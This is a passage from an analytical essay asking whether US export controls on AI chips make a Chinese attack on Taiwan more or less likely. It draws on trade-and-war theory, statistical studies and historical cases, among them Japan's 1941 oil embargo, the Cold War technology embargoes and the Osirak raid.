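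By the same logic, sanctions can leave the target with a reason to wait or give it a reason to attack, depending on how severe they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China's chance of prevailing in a conflict would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 if the United States did nothing. Controls that held it to 0.55 would calm American fears while leaving China still gaining and therefore with a reason to wait. Controls that pushed it down to 0.4 would relieve the United States by making China the declining state in Fearon's model. Both sides prefer peace in the moderate range between these outcomes. Nobody can say with confidence where the chip controls fall, because that depends on how much AI adds to military power. Washington also cannot aim precisely for the moderate range, because the progress of its own AI companies shifts the balance too.

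Unlike the sanctions in the model, the main chip controls have been in force since 2022, so China cannot hope to avoid them by striking first. An attack on Taiwan would not lift them and would almost certainly bring much harsher ones. The stronger motive to act is therefore fear of future tightening. But the unsteadiness of American policy, which makes US promises to China less believable, also gives Beijing a reason to wait. Chinese leaders saw Washington change course on the H20 and the H200 and can reasonably hope for another reversal, a hope that an attack would end.

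## Trade dependence and war in theory and statistics

In the worked example with invented numbers, China would lose 52 points from a war instead of 60 after the controls cut its chip trade with Taiwan. Nobody knows how much the controls actually reduce China's expected losses, or whether that reduction affects Beijing's decision. People argued about whether trade prevents war long before computer chips existed, and their competing answers have very different implications for the controls.

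### The two claims behind the silicon shield

"Silicon shield" covers two claims, and either could be true without the other. The deterrence claim is that China will not attack Taiwan because a war would stop the fabs that supply China's economy. The commitment claim is that the United States will defend Taiwan because American companies cannot do without those fabs. In *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, accepts that American reliance gives Washington a major stake in peace but doubts that Chinese reliance deters Beijing.

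Chip controls bear mainly on the deterrence claim, because they reduce what China gets from Taiwan in peacetime. Two months before the first controls, Chinese companies could make only about 6 per cent of the chips that China's electronics industry needed, and TSMC supplied most of the rest, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022). Those figures cover chips of every kind, including many for phones and household appliances. The chip controls stopped sales of the best AI chips but left most of the other trade alone. After the October 2022 rules, CFR still put China's chip imports from all countries at over $400 billion a year. The chip controls therefore removed a small part, by value, of the trade that is supposed to deter China. The foundry rules could remove more, especially if the November 2026 version does cover smartphone processors.

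The commitment claim rests on American companies' need for Taiwan's fabs, and they need those fabs whether or not China can buy chips. If anything, the controls give Washington another reason to defend the island, because the controls would achieve little if China captured the fabs and could run them. The claim weakens as companies build fabs elsewhere, which CFR expected to take decades.

CFR doubts deterrence because, it argues, China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. That is probably right, but a declaration of independence is an extreme case. CFR itself describes the fabs as a brake on hostilities, and an economic cost too small to prevent a war over independence might still prevent one in a year when Beijing is under no pressure to act.

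Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, is also sceptical. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a chapter of a 2023 report by the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society, he writes that Beijing is not yet deterred by a silicon shield, and that chips are unlikely to be a primary factor in a decision to invade. Some nationalist commentators in China even see the fabs as a reason to attack, mistakenly assuming that China could simply nationalise them and keep them running.

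The long peace in the strait doesn't settle whether dependence on Taiwanese chips deters China from attacking. China had refrained from invading for almost four decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, so something else must have held it back for much of that time. The political scientist Peter Harris argues in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion* that successful deterrence generally leaves few observable traces, and that outsiders never really know what is stopping an adversary.

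### Trade as a cost of war

The oldest theory is that trade prevents war because countries that trade heavily lose customers and suppliers when they fight, which gives them more reason to settle. It is called the opportunity cost theory, after the economists' term for what someone gives up by choosing one course over another. In the terms of Powell's model, trade enlarges the surplus that both sides keep by not fighting, so it takes a larger shift in power to make bargaining break down.

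Realists, who think states care above all about their security, reply that dependence makes a state vulnerable. A state that relies on foreign supplies may try to seize them before someone cuts them off. In his review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, the political scientist Jack Snyder finds considerable evidence for both views.

Even if the opportunity-cost theory is right that trade makes China more reluctant to fight, it leaves out how others might respond. Politicians in Taipei and Washington who know that China would lose a great deal from a war may feel freer to test its patience, for instance with steps towards formal independence. Trade might then change what China puts up with in peacetime more than it changes the risk of war.

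Under this theory, the chip controls raise the risk of war only in proportion to the trade they stop, which is small compared with everything else China would lose in a war.

### Copeland and the expectation of future trade

Dale Copeland tried to resolve the dispute in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). His trade-expectations theory holds that dependence makes a state peaceful while its leaders expect trade to continue, and makes it dangerous when they expect to lose it. A simple formula captures the reasoning. Let G be what a state gains if trade continues, L what it suffers if others cut the trade off, and p the probability its leaders put on trade continuing. The expected value of the trade is then

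pG − (1 − p)L

A state that has built its industry around imports is worse off after losing them than if it had never had them, so L can be larger than G. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a heavily dependent state has G = 10 and L = 30, and a less dependent one has G = 4 and L = 6.

| Probability that trade continues | Heavily dependent state | Less dependent state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 |
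| 0.7 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −10 | −1 |

Heavy dependence on trade makes peace more attractive when the outlook for trade is good and much less attractive when it is bad. This year's trade volume would not show which situation a country is in.

Applied to the controls, this shifts attention from the chips China has already lost to the goods it still buys. If Chinese leaders read the controls as a sign that machine parts, design software or ordinary chips will be next, p falls for a far larger volume of trade. The controls could then do more harm by lowering Beijing's expectations of future trade than by blocking current sales. By the same reasoning, a believable promise not to extend the restrictions could do some good even if Washington lifted none of them.

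Poor trade prospects give a state a reason to fight only if war would improve them. Japan in 1941 could hope to capture oil fields, but China could not gain a secure supply of AI chips by invading Taiwan, and the invasion would put most of its other trade at risk.

Copeland's theory also assumes that states want security above all. A Chinese review of the book, by Hu (2021) of Peking University, notes that the theory sets aside other aims, such as welfare, social cohesion and honour. This assumption is questionable for Taiwan, which Beijing describes as a matter of national unity. A government that wants the island for its own sake may be willing to lose trade over it even when the outlook for trade is excellent.

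Expectations are also hard to measure, so Copeland relied on case studies of some forty episodes of great-power conflict instead of a regression. Anyone reading these cases has to distinguish leaders who turned to war because they expected to lose trade from leaders who were already preparing for war and therefore expected their partners to stop trading with them. This is difficult because both would leave worried memoranda about supplies in the archives.

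### Chokepoints instead of trade volume

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that the amount of trade matters much less in deterring war than what the countries trade. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy exports to Europe, and afterwards found other buyers with manageable disruption. In their view, the deterrent is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that one firm or country controls and nobody can replace in the short run.

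Chipmaking depends on inputs from many countries. TSMC's most advanced production lines need ASML's EUV machines, which need light sources from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. The design software comes mostly from American companies and many of the specialty chemicals from Japan. If TSMC could make its chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, Pham and Scholten write, the incentives would favour an invasion, because China could seize the fabs and take the lead in the industry. But without the foreign inputs, the captured fabs would soon stop working. They call this arrangement the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

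*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), published in the *Review of International Political Economy*, is the academic study behind their article. It examines all international crises and whether they escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record the conditions present in each case and look for combinations that regularly occur with an outcome. The study finds that trade within complex supply chains promotes peace on the whole, and that moving production home can unintentionally harm peace. It also includes a case study of the chip industry and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

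The result indicates that a chokepoint lowers the risk of war, but the method does not estimate by how much. Supply chains as intricate as the one for advanced chips are recent, so few of the crises in any historical collection can have involved one. The chip industry illustrates the theory well, but it is not independent proof, since no crisis over Taiwan has yet tested whether Chinese leaders would hold back for this reason.

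A chokepoint can restrain China in two ways. Suppliers could refuse to serve fabs under Chinese occupation, which would make the fabs less valuable to China, and they could also penalize China by cutting off factories on the mainland. Existing controls do not make captured fabs easier to run, but they reduce the penalty because China has already lost some of what the suppliers could have withheld.

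Making Taiwan less valuable to seize does not protect against a blockade or strikes meant to cut off American companies. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their mechanism works best against a full-scale invasion, but they think it could also deter lesser measures if other governments make clear in advance which Chinese actions would bring retaliation.

Another objection comes from prospect theory in psychology, which holds that people tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Leaders who see their country as the weaker party in a supply chain, and fear that others are about to push it out, may therefore risk war even when weighing the costs would favor restraint.

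### What the statistical studies found

Most statistical studies of trade and war compare pairs of countries year by year. The outcome they usually measure is a militarised dispute, meaning any threat, display or use of military force by one government against another, and most such disputes cause no deaths.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett's *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997) became the standard statement of the case that trade reduces conflict. They examined pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985, limiting the sample to pairs that were neighbours or included a major power, since most others have little chance of fighting. They measured dependence as trade between the two countries relative to GDP, using the figure for the less dependent partner, reasoning that the partner with less to lose is freer to fight. Using regression to control for other influences such as democracy and alliances,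 they found that pairs with higher dependence by this measure had fewer disputes.

Katherine Barbieri had reached a nearly opposite result in 1996, in *Economic Interdependence: A Path to Peace or a Source of Interstate Conflict?* In her data from 1870 to 1938, low to moderate dependence was associated with fewer disputes, but very close economic ties were associated with more. She found that economic ties had little if any influence on full-scale wars.

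The findings conflict partly because the studies cover different periods and partly because they measure dependence differently. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade with that partner relative to GDP. If a country's foreign trade equals 4 per cent of its GDP and half of that trade is with one neighbour, it depends heavily on the neighbour by Barbieri's measure (50 per cent) but hardly at all by Oneal and Russett's (2 per cent). Neither measure would detect a dependence on AI chips, because they make up a modest share of both trade and GDP, however important they are.

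A more recent paper by Ling Feng, Qiuyue Huang, Zhiyuan Li and Christopher Meissner estimates that doubling the trade between two countries reduces their probability of militarised conflict by roughly 30 per cent. Trade also softens the perception of enmity between them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which summarises the paper in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, regards it as a major step towards measuring the effect credibly.

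If the same proportional relation holds for smaller changes, halving trade would raise the probability of conflict by about 43 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43), while cutting trade by a tenth would raise it by only about 6 per cent, for example from 2 per cent a year to 2.1. AI chips are a small part of what the countries trade, so restricting them should make little difference if they affect the risk of conflict no more than other goods of the same value. The controls would have a large effect only if chips affect that risk far more than such goods do, or if the controls spread to much more of the trade.

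Other studies test the logic of preventive war. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson observed that leaders act on the shifts in power they expect, whereas researchers had mostly measured shifts that had already happened. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), they estimated the shifts that leaders could have foreseen and found that conflict was more likely where the expected shift was larger. This supports Fearon's mechanism in general but is less useful for AI, because the field's standard index of national power counts soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use and population. A lead in AI would not affect that index until it changed one of these.

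### From many pairs of countries to one

An average over thousands of pairs is a reasonable starting point for thinking about any one of them, but China and Taiwan are far from average. Most trading partners do not dispute whether one of them has the right to exist as a separate state. China and Taiwan have also traded heavily for decades while the PLA prepared to invade.

Comparing countries in pairs is also a poor fit for the chip controls, which involve at least three parties. An American rule stops a Taiwanese company from selling to a Chinese one, and a war over Taiwan could bring in the United States and Japan. A regression on pairs records Taiwan's lost sales only as a drop in trade between Taiwan and China. Beijing knows that the United States wrote the rule, so it may direct any resentment at Washington.

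Causation may also run the other way. Governments restrict trade with countries they already distrust, and Washington imposed the chip controls because it saw China as a military rival. Even if such controls were always followed by war, the rivalry might explain both. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying changes in trade that have nothing to do with politics, such as those caused by a fall in shipping costs. But export controls are political by definition, so even a sound estimate based on cheaper shipping could be a poor guide to what happens when one government deliberately cuts off another.

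Finally, most of these studies are about disputes, which China and Taiwan have all the time, but the question here is how likely a blockade or an invasion is. Barbieri found no effect on major wars, but these are so rare that there may have been too few to detect an effect. For AI chips specifically, the statistics are consistent with a small effect on the risk of war or with none.

### The argument that controls use up a threat

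Jared McKinney and Peter Harris make the most direct case that chip controls weaken deterrence. In *Deterrence Gap* (2024), a monograph for the US Army War College, they argue that four trends have made an invasion likely within ten years: China's exclusion from the global chip supply chain, the erosion of the "One China" formula, slower Chinese growth and a military balance that will favour China for only a limited time.

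A threat deters only if the threatened state will be worse off if it attacks than if it holds back. Before October 2022, China could buy advanced chips in peacetime and would have lost them in a war. Since then, it has gone without the best ones in peacetime too. In *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), McKinney and Harris write that China now bears in peacetime losses it would otherwise have suffered only in wartime. If the PLA began to gather landing ships, Washington could not threaten to stop selling Blackwell chips to China, because it has never sold them there.

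The logic is sound but assumes that the loss is permanent. Suppose the missing chips are worth the 8 points by which the cost of war fell in the worked example. If Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington will relax the controls in peacetime, and none after an attack, then attacking still forfeits an expected 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, so some of the deterrent remains. Pham and Scholten would strengthen it by giving the controls expiry dates and stating the conditions for lifting them. But if China receives chips in return for calming a crisis, it has an incentive to start another.

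Washington could also restore the threat of a cutoff by selling chips again, as it tried to do with the H200. The result was discouraging for this theory, because Beijing chose to keep hundreds of thousands of the chips out of the mainland. A threat to withhold them would therefore have done little to deter it.

Keeping a threat in reserve also has a drawback, because nobody can be sure that the government would carry it out. High-value businesses in the dominant power tend to oppose its use of supply chains as a weapon, according to *Wars without Gun Smoke*, an article in *International Security*. If Nvidia had been earning tens of billions of dollars a year in China when a crisis came, Beijing might reasonably have expected it to lobby against a cut-off. The US government gave some evidence that it would accept larger losses in a war when it imposed the controls in 2022 despite the cost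 to its own companies. Later reversals, including the decision to allow sales of the H200 to China, weakened that evidence.

An unused threat also loses force over time. China set out to end its dependence on foreign chips well before the controls. Pottinger recounts that its State Council issued a plan in 2014 to meet 70 per cent of the country's demand with domestic production by 2025. Pham and Scholten are probably right that controls speed up this effort, but China's dependence would still have shrunk without the controls, though more slowly.

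### What is left to threaten

The United States and its partners could still cut off a great deal that China buys today.

Chipmaking machines are the most important item after chips themselves. Chinese fabs still use foreign equipment that needs spare parts and servicing. The Chinese companies that hope to replace this equipment also depend on foreign suppliers. Naura, the largest of them, has bought power supplies, vacuum systems and other components from American, European and Japanese firms, according to Pottinger. A wartime embargo could therefore disrupt both China's existing production lines and its plans for new ones.

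A government that lifts an export restriction can threaten to impose it again. The Trump administration restricted sales of chip-design software to China in 2025 and lifted the restriction that July, so Chinese designers again have access to updates and support that they would lose in a war. Japan could also stop supplying photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that fabs use to print circuits. Taiwan and South Korea could withhold the ordinary chips and memory that go into Chinese cars, phones and appliances, though China would lose many of Taiwan's chips anyway if fighting or a blockade closed the island's fabs.

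China would risk far larger losses outside the chip industry. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China holds more than $3 trillion in reserves, much of it in dollars and other Western currencies, and its banks need dollars to finance trade. The Stimson Center judged that China, as the world's leading trading country, would lose the most economically from an attack on Taiwan. The AI chips that China no longer receives only slightly reduce what it stands to lose from a war.

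A large threat can still lack credibility, however. Sanctions on China would hurt the countries imposing them much more than sanctions on Russia did, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths and manufactured goods. Beijing might doubt that Germany or Japan would accept a depression over Taiwan, particularly if the attack consisted of coastguard inspections rather than a landing. Shipping insurers and foreign investors would pull back without any government's order, so that part of the damage is more credible. Chip restrictions have the advantage of needing only a few governments to agree.

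McKinney and Harris accept that strong economic threats remain available. They recommend that Taiwan and its partners prepare sanctions in advance, and that Taiwan threaten to disable its own fabs. Their objection is therefore that the controls have removed one deterrent while others are weakening, and it holds only to the extent that they are right about the others. The loss of that one deterrent might matter if China's decision is close, but not if military resistance and general sanctions would deter China anyway.

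### Whether firmer ties among US partners would make Beijing less confident

Pottinger, by contrast, thinks Xi would go to war over Taiwan out of optimism, believing both that force would achieve more than patience and that China could manage the economic shock. He therefore wants Washington to coordinate its chip policy closely with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others, which might make Beijing less confident that it could withstand the loss of supplies after an attack.

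Pottinger's model is the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Under his plan, the partners would limit sales to China of machines for making both older and advanced chips, and of the components that Chinese toolmakers need. They would also move more production of chips and circuit boards out of China. His main aim is to prevent China from making so many chips that it could cut off everyone else's supply, not to stop finished chips from reaching China, though he would stop those for weapons, supercomputers and surveillance.

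This argument supports equipment controls more than chip controls, and the two have opposite effects on China's dependence. A government that cared only about keeping China dependent would sell it plenty of chips but refuse to sell it the machines to make them.

Copeland's theory suggests that the risk of war would be greatest if China remained dependent and saw its suppliers organising against it, because L would then be high and p low. If Pottinger is right that confidence would lead Beijing to war, a united group of suppliers makes an attack less likely by making the consequences look unmanageable. If Beijing would instead be driven by fear of being shut out, as Copeland's theory implies, the same group could make an attack more likely, although China would still need some reason to think that a war would leave it better supplied.

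The partners' unity is in doubt. Pham and Scholten point to the second Trump administration's tariff threats against Europe and to Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi's overtures to European leaders in March 2026. They agree with Pottinger that the deterrent depends on allies acting together, but they expect broad controls to speed up China's escape from dependence, while he expects them to delay it. They find credible the assessments that China won't have a working EUV machine before 2030, so the allies would still be able to withhold that technology for some years.

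## Historical cases of states denied technology or resources

People who warn that export controls can lead to war usually have Japan in mind. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and in December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. The cut-off helped cause the war, but it followed two years of lesser restrictions, and by then Japan had been fighting in China for four years.

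### Japan's oil, 1937 to 1941

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, without expecting a full-scale war. By 1941 it held the ports and much of the north but could not finish the campaign. The fighting consumed oil, most of which Japan had to import. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), imports made up 90 per cent of Japan's oil, and at least three-quarters of them came from the United States. Lehmann (2009) puts the American share of Japan's oil supplies in the 1930s at 80 per cent. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

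The United States tightened its restrictions gradually. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan. A year later it stopped sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some grades of steel and scrap iron. Over the following months it added the rest of the scrap, then iron ore, steel and copper. Meanwhile Japan signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. President Roosevelt still allowed sales of ordinary oil because he thought a complete embargo would drive Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies.

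Japan first tried to get the Dutch oil by negotiation. The talks broke down in mid-June 1941, and Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) links their failure to Japan's decision two weeks later to obtain the oil even at the risk of a wider war. Japan's leaders made that decision at an Imperial Conference, where ministers and military chiefs ratified policy in front of the emperor. They resolved to build a Japanese-led bloc in East Asia "regardless of any change in the world situation", according to the translation in the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Reached Following the Imperial Conference of July 2, 1941*. At the end of July, Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, within reach of the Dutch and British colonies.

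Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch did the same. The order required Japanese buyers to get a licence before spending their dollars, but it did not ban oil sales. Roosevelt meant to grant some licences and refuse others, keeping a noose around Japan's neck that he could "jerk now and then". Officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department refused every application. Roosevelt found out weeks later and, for reasons that remain unclear, let the refusals stand. Japan lost nearly 90 per cent of its imported oil, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

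The severity of the response astonished the Japanese government, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a history that former Japanese officers compiled for the US Army after the war. Japan had moved into Indochina partly to frighten the Dutch into selling it oil, and as a result it lost its American supply as well.

### What the Imperial Conferences heard about time

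At the next Imperial Conference, on 6 September, Admiral Osami Nagano gave two reasons for haste, recorded in the *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*. Japan was using up its oil and other war materials every day, and American forces were growing so quickly that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them by the second half of 1942. Nagano admitted that Japan had no means of subduing the United States by invasion or of breaking its will to fight. He hoped to seize the resource-rich colonies at the start of the war and use them to endure a long conflict.

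Teiichi Suzuki, head of Japan's economic planning board, warned in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki* that the fuel reserve would run out by June or July 1942 even under strict rationing. If Japan took the southern colonies within three or four months, he expected some oil after about half a year and full use of the resources after two years. The University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* records that the conference gave diplomacy until early October to show results. The first minimum demand on the accompanying list was that Britain and the United States not obstruct Japan's war in China.

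By the end of October the planning board had calculated how long Japan's oil would last if the war began in December. It had 8.4 million tons stored at home. The last column below follows from the board's other figures.

| Year of war | Oil expected from captured fields (million tons) | Stock left at year's end | Implied consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.7 |
| Second | 2.6 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
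| Third | 5.3 | 0.7 | 4.75 |

At the lowest point, Japan would have had about 11 days' supply left. If it waited until March 1942 to attack, the board expected demand to exceed supply by the middle of the second year, forcing Japan to stop fighting. A delay of a few months would therefore have made a barely possible war impossible to sustain.

The leaders' estimates were less precise than they seemed, because they did not agree. Nagano had told the emperor in the summer that the navy had oil for a year and a half of war. Suzuki's forecast of June or July 1942 is hard to reconcile with his own board's October figures, which imply that the stock would last 15 months at wartime rates even with no new supply. Record puts the stock at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. All these figures supported an early decision, but the most alarming ones exaggerated how soon it had to be made.

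Prince Konoye's government fell in October without a settlement, and General Hideki Tojo, the army minister, replaced him. Tojo warned colleagues that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. His cabinet set a deadline of the end of November for diplomacy, and in one proposal it offered to move Japanese troops out of southern Indochina in return for American oil. On 26 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied by demanding that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina altogether. An Imperial Conference on 1 December decided on war.

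### Whether the embargo or Japan's ambitions caused the war

Dale Copeland argues that states become dangerous when they expect to lose vital trade, and he treats Japan as his most important case. He defends his reading in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, a set of reviews and a reply (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). He argues that Japan's leaders knew their economy might eventually recover from the loss of American oil, but that the oil-rich United States and Soviet Union would have overtaken them in the meantime. In his account, fear of this relative decline drove them into a preventive war they would rather have avoided.

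However, Copeland believes that with more oil Japan would have attacked the Soviet Union, which was then struggling to hold off Germany, and that Roosevelt kept the embargo in place knowing it would draw Japan south instead. If he is right, Japan would have gone to war anyway, and the embargo determined only whom it attacked. Pearl Harbor would then be much weaker evidence that export controls provoke war than people usually assume.

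Other scholars put Japan's ambitions first, and argue that it worried about oil because it wanted an empire that needed so much of it. Morton, a US Army historian, recounts in *Japan's Decision for War* that in 1936, five years before the oil ran short, the government adopted an army programme to dominate the Asian mainland and expand into south-east Asia for bases and raw materials. By January 1941 Japanese pilots were photographing the Malayan coast and Admiral Yamamoto was working on an attack on Pearl Harbor. Richard Maass, one of the roundtable's reviewers, objects that the fear of decline Copeland describes is hard to tell apart from a wish to rise.

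Record combines the two explanations. He calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war but thinks pride and the threat of economic ruin determined the final decision, since Washington was asking Japan to give up its empire as a condition of trade. In the same collection, by McAllister and colleagues, Benjamin Fordham adds that political assassinations in the 1930s had helped leave Japan with uncompromising leaders, and that others might have chosen differently. American historians have also blamed the United States. In *The China Card*, Pash mentions Herbert Feis's emphasis on rigid diplomacy and bureaucratic infighting, and Charles Beard's claim that Roosevelt secretly manoeuvred Japan into war.

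The timing of Japan's preparations supports something close to Record's view. In March 1941 the navy had only a very rough study of a total war against Britain and the United States. The army and navy agreed on a plan of attack in mid-August, within three weeks of the freeze. The former officers who reported this had reason to present the war as forced on them, but Morton's account agrees with theirs on the sequence. Japan was in China and needed the oil because of its own ambition, but the embargo explains much of why it attacked that winter. If chip controls worked the same way, they could bring forward a war that Beijing already had other reasons to want.

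### Oil in 1941 and AI chips today

Japan's fleet burned oil, so the country's position got worse every day that it did nothing. China's data centres can keep using their existing chips for years, though the controls slow China's growth relative to American companies. Nagano had a similar worry about the American build-up, but he was also running out of oil, whereas Chinese planners cannot predict a month in which their data centres would stop. The controls were also slow to affect results. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, even though the controls were already in force. The gap could still grow as American companies install more chips, but a slow and uncertain decline gives leaders time to try other remedies.

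Japan expected conquest to supply what it lacked. It captured the Indies' oil fields within months and got many of them working again, but American submarines later sank so many tankers that almost no oil reached Japan in 1945. Taiwan's fabs would be less useful to a conqueror, since they could not run for long without foreign supplies. Yet China could hurt the United States by stopping the fabs. Japan could not do the same by taking the Indies, because they pumped only 3 per cent of the world's oil in 1940, while the United States pumped 63 per cent. Denying chips to a rival is an important motive in the case for a blockade of Taiwan, but Japan had no similar motive for seizing the Indies.

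Japan had few substitutes for American oil in 1941. Suzuki's board concluded that synthetic fuel plants could not produce useful quantities in time. China today can buy weaker chips from Huawei, rent some computing power abroad and write software that needs less of it. These substitutes are worse than Nvidia's best chips, but they are improving. In November 1941 Tokyo asked for American oil as a condition of peace, whereas in 2026 Beijing held back H200s that Washington had already approved for sale.

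Japan was also already at war in China. Its troops there needed fuel, and the United States would restore trade only if they left. Yoshimichi Hara, who presided over the emperor's advisory council, told the December conference that further concessions would wipe out what Japan had gained since its war with China in 1894. China today is not fighting a war that depends on AI chips, and the United States has not asked it to give up territory in return for them. Chinese leaders can therefore put up with the controls without a public surrender. But the United States has never named a concession that would end the controls, so China cannot negotiate their removal.

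Finally, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas Japan had none, so nobody can threaten China with the destruction that Japan suffered without risking the same in return. Both Beijing and Washington have much more to fear from a war than either side had in 1941, which should make China more cautious than Japan was. But nuclear weapons could also make China bolder, because it might hope that they would keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Most Japanese leaders assumed that an attack on the British and Dutch colonies would bring the Americans in.

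These differences make China's position much less desperate than Japan's. The way the restrictions came about is more troublingly similar. Roosevelt intended an adjustable licensing system, but his officials turned it into a total embargo that he had not planned. Chip controls also work through licences, and foreign governments have to judge American intentions from refusals and rule changes that may reflect an agency's decisions more than the president's. Even outsiders could see Japan's deadline approaching. Two months into the blockade, Time magazine wrote that Japan's "reserve of time" was growing short and that only the United States could alter the limit.

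### Technology embargoes during the Cold War

The longest technology embargo of modern times did not lead to an attack. From 1950 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions on sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. They withheld arms, nuclear materials and many civilian goods with military uses, eventually including advanced computers and chipmaking machines.

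The Soviet Union copied American computers, stole designs and bought equipment through front companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold it machine tools and controllers suited to making quieter submarine propellers. None of this closed the technological gap with the West. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned publicly that advances in electronics and precision weapons were transforming warfare. Soviet leaders had good reason to think their military position would worsen with time, and they were frightened enough to have their spies look for signs that NATO was about to launch a nuclear attack.

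The Soviet Union did not go to war over the Western technology embargo, although some of Europe's best engineering companies were in West Germany, close to Soviet tank divisions. Under Mikhail Gorbachev it turned to economic reform and arms control instead. This may be the closest precedent for the chip controls, because a nuclear power was falling behind in computing under a long embargo. But the Soviet Union had its own oil and raw materials and traded relatively little with the West, so it had less to lose from the embargo than China has. West Germany also had a firm American guarantee, which Taiwan lacks, and Moscow did not claim it as a province. The case is good evidence that fear of technological inferiority need not cause a war, but it is weaker evidence about how a government will act when it already wants the territory where the technology is made.

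China was under a nearly total American embargo for two decades. The United States imposed it in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, and President Nixon ended it in 1971. Allied governments agreed to restrict trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957. China at first got machinery and training from the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union cut off help with nuclear weapons in 1959 and recalled its experts the next year, China continued the work alone and tested a bomb in 1964.

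China did use force against Taiwan during the embargo. In 1954 and again in 1958, it shelled islands near the Chinese coast that Taiwan's government held, and in 1955 it captured a few of them. Capturing them could not have given China any embargoed goods, and historians usually explain the two crises by the growing American alliance with Taiwan and by Mao's domestic politics. China never tried to invade the main island, but it had few landing ships and faced the US Seventh Fleet, so this shows little about how much it wanted to. The embargo can at least count as a case in which China responded to denial by finding another supplier and then building the technology itself.

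### Strikes on a rival's nuclear programme

If China attacked Taiwan to slow American AI, it would be trying to stop a rival from acquiring a technology, as several governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered trying to stop China in 1963 and 1964, when it was close to testing its first bomb. Officials studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963, Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would help or at least stand aside, but Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest.

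A 1964 State Department study concluded that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking. An attack might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and China could rebuild those it hit. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb a month later. This reasoning closely fits the theory of preventive war, because the United States expected power to shift against it only modestly and an attack would only have delayed that shift.

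Israel made the opposite decision about Iraq. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli leaders believed would produce material for a bomb. Prime Minister Menachem Begin acted before the reactor started operating, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over the city. He also faced an election within weeks and feared that a successor would not order the raid. Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little in response. The raid destroyed the reactor but probably made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. Iraq then began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991.

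Osirak was a single target, and Israel could destroy it in one raid against an enemy with no good way to retaliate. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in similar circumstances in 2007. An attack on Taiwan's fabs would be physically easy for China's missile forces, but it would harm the economy of a nuclear-armed rival and much of the rest of the world, including China. That makes it more like the strike that Washington rejected in 1964 than the one that Israel carried out. The main difference from 1964 is how large a shift in power the attacker expects. Johnson's advisers thought they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, but a Chinese leader convinced that the United States was about to gain permanent supremacy through AI might accept greater risks.

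### Russia in 2022

Some critics of the chip controls argue that Washington should have saved the threat of a cut-off for a crisis. Western governments used such a threat against Russia. As Russian forces gathered around Ukraine in late 2021, President Biden told Vladimir Putin that an invasion would bring severe economic measures. In January 2022 American officials said these would include restrictions on chips, using the foreign direct product rule they had applied to Huawei. Russia invaded on 24 February, and Washington announced the controls that day.

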